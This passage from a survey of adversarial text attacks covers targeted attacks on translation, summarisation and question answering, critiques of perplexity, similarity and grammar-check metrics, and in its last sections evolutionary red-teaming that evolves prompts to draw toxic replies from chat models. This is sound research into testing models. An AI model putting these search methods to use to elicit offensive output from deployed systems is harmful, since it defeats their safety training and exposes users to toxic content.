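The difference on the right measures how far the keyword trails the highest-scoring other word at that position. The outer minimum selects the position where it trails by the least. Once the keyword leads by ε, a larger lead doesn't improve the objective. With several keywords, the attack skips positions that one of them already occupies, so that it doesn't try to put two keywords in the same place.

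The attack follows the gradient of L through the input's word embeddings, and after every step it replaces each changed embedding with that of a real word. When Cheng and colleagues made this replacement only once, at the end, all 100 of their trial attacks failed. Another term in the objective penalizes changing many words.

They tested Seq2Sick on a model that summarizes news and one that translates English into German. The inputs averaged 30.1 and 11.5 words. The average number of changed words is in brackets:

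| Goal | News summaries | Translations |
|---|---|---|
| Output differs from the original at every position | 86.0% (2.2) | 89.4% (3.5) |
| One chosen keyword | 99.8% (2.0) | 100.0% (1.8) |
| Two chosen keywords | 96.5% (5.0) | 91.0% (4.0) |
| Three chosen keywords | 43.0% (8.9) | 69.6% (5.3) |

Cheng and colleagues didn't report results for an ordinary untargeted attack, which they considered trivial because changing a single "the" in the output would be enough. Getting one chosen word into the output was nearly as easy, but getting three keywords into a translation required changing almost half of the input.

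*Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues, 2023) improved on Seq2Sick with a similar white-box attack. The attack keeps new words close in meaning to the old ones by comparing their embeddings in a separate language model instead of the victim model. It got the word for "war" into 99.3% of French translations and 83.8% of German ones, compared with 86.7% and 27.4% for Seq2Sick. Inserting the French word took 8.2 seconds per sentence, while Seq2Sick took 38.4.

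Sadrizadeh and colleagues also used the victim's nth most likely word as the keyword. In French, the success rate rose from 76.1% for the second most likely word to 85.5% for the 100th, which seems to contradict the tenfold drop found in 2018. The position of the word probably explains the difference. The 2018 attack had to replace a particular word, while the newer one looks for the easiest position in every round. When they fixed the position, their success rate dropped sharply. But with less likely keywords, the average similarity between the altered and original sentences fell from 0.91 to 0.84.

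### How many of the chosen errors are errors?

A keyword in the output is weak evidence that an attacker can choose the wrong answer if the attack put the keyword's equivalent in the input. To get "police arrest" into a summary of a story about food shortages, Seq2Sick changed the opening to "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter". In another story, it inserted "cops cops". The summaries are nonsense, but so are the altered stories, and it is somewhat reasonable for a summary of text about detectives apprehending something to mention a police arrest.

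Cheng and colleagues argued that their attack preserves meaning because a sentiment classifier gave a different result for only 2.2% of the altered texts. This is weak evidence, since adding detectives to a story can change its meaning without making it more positive or negative.

Even an edit unrelated to the keyword may not produce an error. In Sadrizadeh and colleagues' published example, the keyword was "programme". Their attack changed "bureaucracy" to "workforc", and the translation of "rescue package" elsewhere in the sentence changed from "plan de sauvetage" to "programme de sauvetage". This edit is much subtler than Seq2Sick's, which replaced "package" with "Programs", but "programme de sauvetage" is a reasonable translation of "rescue package". When the keyword is the second most likely word, it will often be a near-synonym of the most likely one, so some of the successes with such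 keywords may be harmless changes of wording.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, measured how often the input was to blame. They attacked an English–Chinese translation model on 1,418 news sentences with two kinds of goal: making a chosen Chinese word appear or making one disappear. Then they used a bilingual dictionary to check whether the attack had added or removed the corresponding English word. If it had, they counted the result as invalid. The last column below is the success rate multiplied by the share of valid results:

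| Goal | Attack | Success rate | Invalid | Valid successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a word appear | TextFooler with gradients | 0.85% | 25.0% | 0.6% |
| Make a word appear | Seq2Sick | 59.2% | 44.2% | 33.0% |
| Make a word disappear | Replacing 30% of the input at random | 53.9% | 64.1% | 19.4% |
| Make a word disappear | TextFooler with gradients | 84.6% | 60.8% | 33.1% |
| Make a word disappear | Targeted Flips | 45.6% | 67.7% | 14.7% |

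Random replacement had a higher success rate than Targeted Flips, an attack built for this goal, so the raw figures are a poor measure of success at it. The true number of errors may be even lower, because the dictionary check only catches edits to the target word itself.

Wu and colleagues propose a stricter test, similar to the search for dropped verbs. The attacker chooses an English word and may change anything else in the sentence. The attack succeeds only if every dictionary translation of the word is missing from the output. The altered sentence should also be fluent and meaningful. Under these rules, random replacement succeeded 10.6% of the time, Seq2Sick 47.2%, and a new white-box attack by Wu and colleagues 72.9%. The new attack uses Gumbel-Softmax to pass gradients through the choice of words, and two language models to keep the text fluent.

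In the stricter test, the attacker chooses which word the model will mistranslate, but not what the model will write instead. This is enough to hide the word "not" in a contract, for example, but not to replace a price with a particular lower one.

### Both goals on the same task

Few experiments report both targeted and untargeted success on a task with more than two labels, and recent black-box work mostly leaves out the targeted case. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) defines the attacker's goal as making the model fail. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* counts any changed label as a success, even against large language models. When a text can have several labels, its attack tries to reduce the overlap between the old and new sets of labels, so the attacker doesn't choose the new labels there either. *Exploiting Class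 Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (2024) reports that a GAN-based attack on a BERT news classifier succeeded 70.2% of the time, but its results table doesn't separate targeted from untargeted success.

The clearest comparison comes from Wang, Pei and colleagues (2019), in *T3*. Their attack resembles the GAN search in that it changes a sentence's vector and decodes the result, but it uses the victim's gradients to choose the direction. An autoencoder that follows the grammatical structure of the sentence does the encoding and decoding. The attack looks for a small change to the vector that also lowers this quantity:

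max(max_{i≠t} Z_i − Z_t, −κ)

Z_i is the victim model's score for label i, so the quantity falls as the score for the target label t rises relative to the highest score among the other labels. It stops falling once the target's score is higher by κ.

T3 adds a new sentence to the original text without changing the rest. In one example, it put "I kept expecting to see chickens and chickens walking around" in front of a scathing restaurant review, and the victim model changed its rating from the most negative to the most positive.

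The victims predicted ratings of one to five stars for Yelp reviews. For the targeted attack, the goal was five stars if the review had originally given fewer than three, and one star if it had given more. "Transferred" means that the attack built its sentences against the other classifier:

| Attack | BERT, any wrong rating | BERT, chosen rating | Second classifier, any wrong rating | Second classifier, chosen rating |
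|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3, white-box | 99.3% | 99.0% | 96.7% | 95.6% |
| Seq2Sick, white-box | 98.8% | 97.4% | 95.2% | 93.3% |
| T3, transferred | 68.6% | 49.9% | 66.9% | 51.6% |
| Seq2Sick, transferred | 51.0% | 21.8% | 58.3% | 33.3% |
| TextFooler, black-box | 31.8% | 4.2% | 39.5% | 11.3% |

With gradients, choosing the wrong answer cost the attacker almost nothing. Without access to the victim's gradients, it cost 15 to 29 percentage points.

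The second of these findings needs a correction. The untargeted rate appears to count every review that ends up with a wrong rating, including those the victim model got wrong before the attack. BERT's accuracy on unaltered reviews was 70.3%, so 29.7% were already wrong, and TextFooler's rate of 31.8% means it had almost no effect. TextFooler was also at a disadvantage because it could edit only the added sentence. The untargeted rates are therefore inflated, and aiming a black-box attack probably reduces its success rate by less than the table suggests.

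Wang and colleagues also planted answers of their choice in a question-answering task, where the model has to find the answer in a paragraph. They turned each question into a statement with a false answer, altered it slightly and added it to the end of the paragraph. For the question "Who ended the series in 1989?", they added "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988", and the model's answer changed from Jonathan Powell to Donald Trump. The added sentence doesn't contradict the paragraph, because it is about a different year and an unnamed program.

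BERT gave the planted answer to 43.4% of the questions, and an older model, BiDAF, to 71.2%. With a fixed trigger phrase of the kind described earlier, the rates were only 1.4% and 21.2%, respectively. When the attacker chose the false answer in advance, BERT's share of correct answers fell from 81.2% to 43.2%. It fell to 29.3% when the attacker chose only the answer's position and the attack determined the words.

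The added sentences also affected people, though much less. Human accuracy fell from 95% to 82% on the reviews and from 91% to 83% on the questions. But most of the wrong human answers were not the ones the attacker had chosen, so the attack steered only the models toward those answers.

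## How fluency and preserved meaning are measured

An attack can produce thousands of texts, far too many for researchers to have people read them all, so they rely on automatic measures. Perplexity and grammar checkers are meant to measure fluency, and comparisons of word vectors and sentence vectors are meant to measure preserved meaning. The share of changed words is often used as a proxy for both. Each of these measures can give a good score to a bad text.

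### Perplexity

A language model gives each word in a text a probability, based on the words before it. For n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose the four words of a short sentence have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.1. Their product is 0.0001, so the perplexity is 10, as if the model had to guess among ten equally likely words each time. If an attack replaces the third word with one that has a probability of only 0.0005, the perplexity rises to about 32. (A real replacement would also affect the probabilities of the words after it.)

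In a long text, the same replacement barely changes the perplexity. If a 100-word review has a perplexity of 10, making one word a hundred times less likely raises the perplexity only to about 10.5. A nonsensical word can therefore spoil the most important sentence of a review without much effect on the score.

Perplexity also doesn't depend on the original text, so "A man is winning a race" can have low perplexity even when the original was about a man walking his dog. Good writing can also have high perplexity. "A grating, emaciated flick", which Morris and colleagues quote from a real film review, would probably have higher perplexity than a bland sentence with a mistake in it.

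Some papers use "perplexity" for a different quantity. The perplexity of 2.79 that Ren and colleagues report is an average negative logarithm. On that scale, with natural logarithms, the four-word sentence above would score 2.3 instead of 10.

### Different language models, different rankings

Perplexity depends on the language model as well as the text. In the CAT-Gen paper, Wang and colleagues scored three attacks with three language models:

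| Language model's training text | TextFooler | 2018 genetic attack | CAT-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Billion Words | 1,853.7 | 964.3 | 729.5 |
| WikiText-103 | 1,805.4 | 1,188.5 | 868.7 |
| WMT news | 336.7 | 479.9 | 358.9 |

They concluded that CAT-Gen's texts were the most fluent. But under the third model, TextFooler moves from last place to first and the genetic attack falls to last, so using only that model would have led to a different conclusion.

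The absolute numbers are even less comparable than the rankings, partly because language models divide text into different units. If one model gives "horrific" a probability of 0.01 as a single unit, the word on its own has a perplexity of 100. If another splits it into two pieces with a probability of 0.1 each, the perplexity per piece is 10, even though the word is just as likely.

Perplexities can differ widely between papers even when both use GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues and Zang and colleagues both used it to score texts from the 2018 genetic attack. On film reviews, Zhang's team reported a perplexity of 421.1, while Zang's team reported 106.1 or 124.2, depending on the victim model. On entailment, the figures were 834.1 and about 230. The teams attacked different victim models and may have prepared the texts differently or used different sizes of GPT-2. Perplexities are therefore only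 worth comparing within one experiment, and preferably under more than one language model.

### Counting grammatical errors

Most studies count errors with LanguageTool, a free proofreading program with thousands of hand-written rules for English. Researchers usually report how many errors the attack added, rather than the total in the altered text, because the original text, written by people, may contain errors too.

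Morris and colleagues found that 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals. Many of the errors were ones that people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick" and "I can't compares friday after next to them". Across 3,115 altered texts from the two attacks, the program found 294 cases of "a" or "an" before a plural, compared with 20 in the originals.

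*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) argues that attacks must avoid grammatical errors because a grammar checker can easily detect them. But in one test, the grammar checker LanguageTool missed most of the errors. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool had found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs in each into a wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per text.

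People seem to notice more errors than LanguageTool does. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants who compared altered texts with their originals found added errors in 40.6% of them, while LanguageTool found errors of any kind in only 17.7%. As attacks changed more words, LanguageTool found more errors, but people who read the altered texts without the originals reported fewer, perhaps because it's hard to point to a grammatical mistake in a sentence that no longer makes sense.

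### Counting changed words

The modification rate is the number of changed words divided by the length of the text. It is easy to calculate and compare between studies, but it counts all changes equally. Replacing "terrible" with "wonderful" in a 100-word review gives a modification rate of 1%, the same as replacing it with "awful".

The rate also makes sense only if the two texts line up word for word. Singh and colleagues calculate it by comparing the texts position by position, which works for substitutions. If an attack inserts one word at the beginning, every later word moves by one place and the whole text may count as changed. The measure is almost meaningless for sentences from a GAN, which can differ from the original in length and structure.

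BLEU, a score from machine translation, is more flexible because it counts the short word sequences that two texts share. Researchers disagree about whether a high score is good. Wang and colleagues treated a low score as evidence that CAT-Gen's texts were diverse, and reported 38.8 compared with 64.3 for the genetic attack. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) treated a high score as evidence that its generator stayed close to the original.

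Their results also show that overlap can be a poor measure of whether a text keeps its label. Two versions of the generator had almost the same BLEU score on successful attacks, 80.3 and 79.9. But only 46% of the first version's texts clearly kept the original sentiment, compared with 64% for the second, which used the counter-fitted embedding to keep words with opposite meanings apart. For both versions, most of the remaining texts had no clear sentiment.

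Xu and colleagues improved on the usual comparison by adjusting all the attacks to about the same success rate before comparing quality.

### Comparing word vectors

To check a single substitution, an attack usually compares the vectors of the old and new words, u and v, by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way. The attack accepts a substitute if the cosine is above one threshold, or if the distance between the vectors is below another.

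Chiang and Lee tested whether this finds synonyms. For words that TextFooler had replaced in news stories, they listed the 30 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embedding and compared them with WordNet. On average, the 30 neighbours contained:

- 0.22 synonyms for the sense the word had in that sentence
- 1.01 synonyms for some other sense
- 1.55 other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend"
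- 27.22 words that were none of these

The counter-fitted substitutes included no antonyms, so counter-fitting had achieved its main purpose. BERT's substitutes were worse, with 0.08 to 0.14 synonyms for the right sense and an occasional antonym.

These figures probably make the embedding look worse than it is. WordNet lists few synonyms, and nobody judged whether the other 27 words were acceptable in context. The 2018 attack also considered only the eight nearest neighbours and checked them with a language model. Still, most words in a list of 30 neighbours evidently aren't strict synonyms.

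A thesaurus doesn't solve the problem either, because it lists synonyms for every sense of a word. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" is a fair substitute for "recommend", but "urge" belongs to another sense. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 substitutions by PWWS, a greedy attack that uses WordNet. Only 20.2% matched the sense of the original word, and 75.4% matched a different one. A program identified the senses, so some of these classifications will be wrong.

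A stricter threshold helps only if good substitutes have higher cosines than bad ones. Chiang and Lee tested this with the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1.0 means a threshold separates the two groups perfectly and 0.5 is what random guessing would achieve. The score was 0.980 for separating synonyms of the right sense from antonyms, 0.627 for separating them from synonyms of the wrong sense, and 0.433, worse than guessing, for separating them from other forms of the same word. Raising the threshold therefore tends to remove real synonyms and keep substitutions like "recommends" for "recommend", which are usually ungrammatical.

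### Comparing whole sentences

A sentence encoder turns a whole text into one vector, and the cosine between two such vectors is used to measure how similar the texts are in meaning. Many attacks use the Universal Sentence Encoder and set a minimum similarity of about 0.85 or lower. They often compare only the changed word and the seven words on each side of it.

Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words of each news story with different kinds of substitutes and measured how much its similarity to the original fell. Even when the substitutes were random common words, the similarity mostly stayed above about 0.80. Antonyms lowered it about as much as synonyms did. The ranges for good and bad substitutes overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. Chiang and Lee point out that most encoders weren't trained to distinguish sentences that share most of their words, and substitution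 attacks produce such sentences.

A high average similarity score can hide errors in individual texts. Singh and colleagues report that GAversary, the genetic attack from 2026, has an average similarity of 0.83 or 0.84 for film reviews and 0.88 for news. Yet one of its altered reviews says that tears "cascade over per screen effortlessly", where the original had "the screen". The attack made this mistake several times, although its published rules forbid replacing "the". The other two attacks in the comparison had slightly higher similarity scores, but one replaced "tears" with "greed" in the same review and the other moved a Senate vote from Wednesday to Thursday.

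All three attacks also changed proper names, including by replacing "Melbourne" with other Australian cities. Writers use city names in similar ways, so the names have similar vectors, but swapping one for another changes what a news story says. The correct label would stay the same for a news topic classifier but might change for a fact-checking system.

### Asking readers about fluency

Zhang and colleagues measured both perplexity and readers' opinions. Three volunteers ranked the texts of three attacks on entailment from 1 (most fluent) to 3 (least fluent):

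| Attack | Perplexity, film reviews | Perplexity, entailment | Average rank, entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 genetic attack | 421.1 | 834.1 | 1.93 |
| Metropolis–Hastings, black-box | 385.6 | 358.8 | 1.80 |
| Metropolis–Hastings, with gradients | 375.3 | 332.4 | 2.03 |

Volunteer readers gave the worst rank to the attack with the lowest perplexity on both tasks. The genetic attack's perplexity on entailment was two and a half times as high, but they ranked it slightly better. They ranked only 20 examples, so the safest conclusion is that they had no clear preference between the two attacks, despite the large difference in perplexity.

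The sampling attacks may also have had an advantage on perplexity, the automatic measure. They favour texts that are likely under one language model, and perplexity measures how likely a text is under another. A low score therefore shows that the search worked as designed, but it isn't independent evidence of fluency.

The swarm attack of Zang and colleagues also did better than the genetic attack on the automatic measures, but readers found its text no more natural. In attacks on BERT using single-sentence reviews, its text had a perplexity of 289.9, compared with 314.2 for the genetic attack, and it raised the number of grammatical errors by 2.0% instead of 5.1%. On a three-point naturalness scale, readers gave the swarm attack 2.180, the genetic attack 2.165 and unaltered sentences only 2.30.

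### Letting people set the thresholds

The wording of a question can change what readers report. When Alzantot and colleagues asked volunteers how similar the altered reviews were to the originals, the average answer fell on the similar side of the scale. Morris and colleagues argue that people may call two texts similar because the texts share most of their words, so they asked instead whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Film reviews altered by the genetic attack averaged 2.70, and texts altered by TextFooler averaged 3.28. Both averages are below 4, the level at which readers agree that the meaning is preserved.

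The researchers then used human judgements to find thresholds that would give texts rated about 4. The cosine between two words had to be at least 0.9, and the similarity between the sentences at least 0.98. They built these thresholds into TextFooler, along with LanguageTool, and attacked BERT again:

| Texts | Success before | Success after | Meaning before | Meaning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
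| Film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Single-sentence film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |

The altered texts also became harder to spot. Readers asked to identify which single-sentence reviews a computer had altered were right 69.2% of the time before the change and 58.8% after it, compared with 50% for guessing.

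A better search did not make up for the lost candidates. Under the strict rules, using the genetic algorithm raised the success rate on the single-sentence reviews from 10.6% to 12.0%, but it also raised the number of queries per text from 27 to 4,432.

The thresholds also rejected good texts, so this result doesn't show that BERT is robust to real synonyms or that only bad texts fool it. The word-vector threshold had by far the largest effect. Removing it raised the success rate on single-sentence reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the sentence threshold raised it to 28.7% and removing the grammar checker raised it to 11.6%. In Chiang and Lee's tests, the same kind of word-vector threshold favoured other forms of a word over its synonyms.

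Chiang and Lee found that many of the changes in the strict attack's texts were wrong verb forms that LanguageTool had missed. Morris and colleagues' leading example changes "Skip the film" to "Skip the films". Readers give it a high rating because the meaning is nearly intact, but the attack exploits a weakness in the grammar checker as well as in BERT. The drop of more than 70 points shows that much of TextFooler's original success depended on poor substitutes, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker with a better source of synonyms would succeed.

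### A survey of 378 readers

Most papers that introduce an attack test it on a handful of readers, if any. Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 reviews, some original and some altered by nine attacks, none longer than 50 words. Participants labelled each text as positive or negative, rated how clear it was, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later, they saw altered texts beside the originals and rated how well the altered texts kept the original meaning. Both ratings ran from 1 to 4.

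The table includes the survey's three evolutionary attacks. The first is Jia and colleagues' version of the 2018 genetic attack, and IGA is another genetic attack.

| Texts | Given the original label | Suspected of alteration | Clarity | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% | 3.44 | – |
| Genetic, Jia and colleagues | 84.2% | 46.5% | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| Genetic, IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.70 | 2.58 |
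| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 2.34 | 1.99 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 | 1.7 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.60 | 2.11 |

The genetic attacks did well on validity. Readers gave the altered texts their original label almost as often as they did the unaltered reviews, and the small differences weren't statistically significant. But readers suspected about half of the altered texts, compared with a fifth of the originals.

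BAE, by contrast, was among the least suspicious attacks, but readers gave its texts the original label only slightly more often than random guessing would. BAE uses BERT to find words that fit the context, and these words can reverse the opinion in a text without hurting its perplexity and grammar scores.

The comparison puts the swarm attack at some disadvantage. The two genetic attacks could change at most 20% of the words, while the survey included texts from the other attacks with up to 40% changed. Dyrmishi and colleagues also chose texts evenly across the range, so heavily edited ones made up a larger share of the survey than they would of the attack's normal output. More changes made readers more suspicious but had no measurable effect on validity, so the swarm attack's low validity probably has more to do with its sememe-based substitutes. This also means that a low modification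 rate did not guarantee that the original label still applied.

Clarity predicted suspicion much better. Readers thought a computer had altered 86.8% of the adversarial texts they rated least clear, but only 25.5% of those they rated clearest. When they suspected a text, they picked out 45.3% of the changed words without being told how many there were.

The survey covered only sentiment in short English texts, so its results may not hold for longer ones.

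### Filtering texts by hand

Human judgement can also decide which texts to keep. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used it to build AdvGLUE, a collection of 4,978 adversarial texts for testing language models on five tasks. They ran 14 attacks, including the particle swarm, and discarded word-level texts with more than 15% of their words changed, as well as texts that fooled the model they were made for but not two others. Five people then labelled each remaining text, and the text was kept only if at least four of them agreed on the original label.

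The paper reports that only around 10% of the examples passed and that about 90% either changed the meaning or misled human annotators. The 90% figure may overstate how often people rejected a text if the 10% is a share of all the texts before automatic filtering, because a text can be filtered out for failing to fool a second model, which has nothing to do with meaning. If the filters had removed 70% of the texts and 10% of the original number had passed both the filters and the human check, people would have rejected two-thirds of what they read.

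The surviving texts were still difficult. ELECTRA, a large language model of the time, averaged 93.16 on the ordinary tasks but only 41.69 on AdvGLUE. Poor texts therefore don't explain all the success of these attacks, although the test was bound to be hard because its texts were selected for fooling several models.

*Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), which applies the same idea to Tibetan, proposes a stricter rule. Several annotators score from 1 to 5 how acceptable an altered text is as a version of the original, and the text stays only if all of them give it a 4 or 5.

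The number of annotators who must accept a text can change the result even when the texts are equally good. Suppose each of five annotators independently accepts a text with a probability of 90%. A rule that requires at least four to accept it keeps the text 92% of the time, but a rule that requires all five keeps it only 59% of the time. Some unaltered texts would fail too, because people often disagree about ordinary entailment pairs. A validity figure therefore needs a comparison with unaltered texts under the same rule, which Dyrmishi and colleagues and Zang and colleagues provide.

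A large language model could do some of this reading. It can answer the same questions as a human judge, such as whether a change preserves the meaning, and it can consider the whole sentence instead of comparing vectors. To check its answers, researchers would need to measure how often it agrees with people on altered texts, and compare that with how often people agree with each other. LanguageTool works well enough on ordinary writing, but Chiang and Lee recommend testing every checking model on the odd sentences that attacks produce. If an attack uses the judge during its search, it may find texts that fool both the judge and the victim model, so the final evaluation should use a different judge or human readers.

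### Does an attack have to look natural?

Some researchers think fluency and preserved meaning are the wrong qualities to require. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, point out that real attackers don't have to write fluently or grammatically, or stay close to an original text. People who post hate speech often write ungrammatically. Real attackers also make much larger edits than synonym attacks do, and they learn from each other's successes.

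Sinha and colleagues therefore judge synthetic attacks by whether training on them protects a model against attacks written by people. They used ANLI, an entailment dataset that crowd workers wrote in three rounds, each time trying to fool a model. The researchers trained a text generator on the first round of human attacks and used it to produce more. In one case, it combined a sentence about the population of Nassau County with one about a mountain resort to get "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016," which no similarity measure would treat as a small change to either sentence.

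The table compares a classifier trained only on the human attacks with one that also had the imitations:

| Human attacks used for testing | Human attacks only | With imitations |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 44.1% | 50.1% |
| Second round | 32.5% | 43.4% |
| Third round | 29.4% | 40.2% |

Training the classifier on synthetic attacks made it less robust when the generator hadn't learned from human attacks. Success rate, correct labels and similarity to past attacks did not predict which generator would give the best protection. The test was limited because the later human attacks were already in the dataset, so nobody tried to fool the newly trained classifier. Attackers who did might have found new weaknesses.

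The finding about labels seems to conflict with Zang and colleagues' finding that hand-picked valid texts protected a model better than unselected ones, but Zang and colleagues tested protection against automatic word substitution, while Sinha and colleagues tested it against attacks by people. Morris and colleagues found no significant gain in robustness from training on texts from either TextFooler or its stricter version. Training on the 7,382 TextFooler texts lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews, while training on the 825 texts from the stricter version raised it slightly.

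Dyrmishi and colleagues base their case for naturalness on what the attacker wants from the reader. Fake news that gets past a filter still has to convince someone, and a phishing email in strange English may fail to. Hate speech can do harm even if it is clumsy, as long as people understand it. An engineer looking for weaknesses may not need readers. Singh and colleagues recommend GAversary for such offline testing, even when its changes are unrealistic.

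Validity matters more than naturalness, because counting a classifier's correct answer on an invalid text as a successful attack makes the classifier look weaker than it is. Ren and colleagues' generator had a higher success rate without its discriminators, but at most 15% of the texts it produced that way were valid.

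## Evolutionary search with a language model as the editor

The 2018 genetic attack swapped single words to change a classifier's label. Researchers now use the same loop to test chat models. The population consists of whole prompts, and a language model acts as the editor, making new prompts by rewording one or combining two. The chat model under test replies to each new prompt, and a judge, usually another model, scores the reply to give the prompt's fitness.

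*How Toxic Can You Get?* (Corbo, Bancale and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version called EvoTox, which keeps one prompt at a time. In each generation, the editor rewrites the prompt in five ways and the chat model replies to all five. Perspective, Google's classifier of offensive comments, gives each reply a toxicity score from 0 to 1. The rewrite with the highest-scoring reply replaces its parent if that score is at least as high as the parent's. The search stops after ten generations, for a total of 50 tests.

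### What the editor changes

The older attacks needed a language model to filter out odd substitutions, but a language model used as the editor already writes fluently. *ReflectivePrompt* (2025), which evolves prompts to improve a model's work, says that using a language model for both mutation and crossover keeps the prompts readable. The search in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) accepts any prompt that isn't empty. Corbo and colleagues asked 81 people to compare prompts for fluency, on a scale where 0 means equally fluent and 0.5 means slightly more fluent. EvoTox's prompts scored 0.14 below the questions it started from.

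One rewrite can replace every word, so the meaning can shift much further in a single step. *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (2026) controls this with four versions of the editor's instructions, for changes ranging from small to large. A shift in meaning does less harm here than in an attack on a classifier, because a test prompt has no correct label to preserve. It only has to be something the chat model should handle well.

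Crossover is harder, since mixing two differently built prompts word by word would produce nonsense. Corbo and colleagues leave it out. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by evolving lists of labels instead of text. In a test of a car's navigation assistant, one parent might be "restaurant, Italian, rated 4" and the other "bar, German, rated 5". Swapping the cuisines gives "restaurant, German, rated 4" and "bar, Italian, rated 5", and the editor then writes a request for each. Fixed rules remove combinations that make no sense, such as a hospital with a cuisine.

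The judge can also give written feedback along with a score. In *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025), which evolves solutions to a user's request, the judge checks each candidate against a list of requirements. The average result is the candidate's fitness, the top half become parents, and the judge's comments guide the editor's changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, reports that such feedback makes the search more targeted.

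### Which edits work

In *ToxSearch*, Shelar and Desell (2025) compared twelve kinds of edit, ten that change one prompt and two that combine a pair. They used the small open model Llama 3.1 8B as both editor and chat model, and Perspective as the judge. Each of their ten runs started from the same 100 questions and lasted 50 generations. The search applies every edit to every selected parent or pair, so two parents produce 22 children per generation and three produce 36.

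The table shows seven of the edits. An output was unusable if the editor refused, didn't write a question or ignored its instructions. The last column leaves out unusable and duplicate prompts.

| Edit | Unusable | Reached the top group | Reached it, if usable and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a word with its opposite | 4.8% | 6.3% | 6.8% |
| Replace a word with a synonym | 12.6% | 5.9% | 7.0% |
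| Translate into Hindi and back | 20.1% | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| Paraphrase | 40.2% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Write a new prompt from the ten best so far | 44.0% | 8.3% | 15.0% |
| Fuse two prompts | 55.7% | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| Join similar sentences from two prompts | 0.0% | 2.0% | 8.7% |

Using a language model as the editor makes a fluency filter unnecessary, but the search still has to check that its outputs are usable. Llama 3.1's own safety training probably explains many of the unusable ones.

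Shelar and Desell conclude that small word edits give the best return. These edits waste fewer attempts, but writing from the ten best prompts reached the top group most often, even counting its failures. Shelar and Desell recommend using that method sparingly, partly because its children scored 0.18 below their parents on average, compared with 0.06 to 0.08 for the other edits. But they measured that drop from the best of the ten examples, a harder comparison. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found only one pair of edits that differed significantly in how often they reached the top group.

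The average child scored lower than its parent under every edit, so progress came from producing many children and keeping the few good ones, as in the older attacks.

### Do the prompts work on other models?

Shelar and Desell gave the 437 best prompts to six other models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The original model's replies had an average toxicity score of 0.342. The other models' averages were between 0.158 and 0.240, which is 30% to 54% lower. Of the six, a smaller Llama model had the lowest average and Qwen 2.5 7B had the highest, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the prompts transferred best within the Llama family. The two smaller Llama models also refused far more often than the other four.

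Some of the drop might have appeared on the original model too. Chat models can reply differently to the same prompt, and the search scored each prompt only once. A prompt that drew an unusually offensive reply by chance would have joined the best group, and a second try would probably have scored lower. Retesting the 437 prompts on the original model would separate this effect from a real failure to transfer.

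The scores were also modest to begin with. A Perspective score is roughly the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, so an average of 0.342 means that most of the "best" prompts still drew replies that the classifier rated as more likely harmless than toxic.

### Keeping the population varied

An early version of ToxSearch, with a population of fixed size, quickly settled on a single topic. A tester learns little from fifty versions of the same failure. One remedy is to divide the population into species, or groups of similar prompts, and usually choose parents from within a species, so that one successful group can't take over the population.

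Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, tested two measures of similarity between prompts and two methods of grouping prompts into species. The first measure compares the prompts' embeddings, and the second uses an entailment model to estimate whether each prompt implies the other. The leader method of grouping assigns a prompt to a species if it is close enough to that species' best member. The chain method links prompts that are close to each other and makes each connected group a species.

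Suppose the distance limit is 0.10, A is 0.08 from B, B is 0.09 from C, and A is 0.16 from C. The chain method can put all three in one species, while the leader method cannot put C in a species led by A. In a preliminary test on 3,139 prompts, the chain method with entailment produced species in which 80.6% of the members were off topic, compared with 1.7% with embeddings.

Each setup then had ten runs of 2,000 prompts, all starting from the same 50. The judge was OpenAI's moderation model, and the search reduced the score by 15% if the reply was a refusal. The table gives medians:

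| Setup | Average score of the best 50 prompts | Species at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, leader | 0.69 | 89 |
| Embeddings, chain | 0.80 | 55 |
| Entailment, leader | 0.63 | 60.5 |
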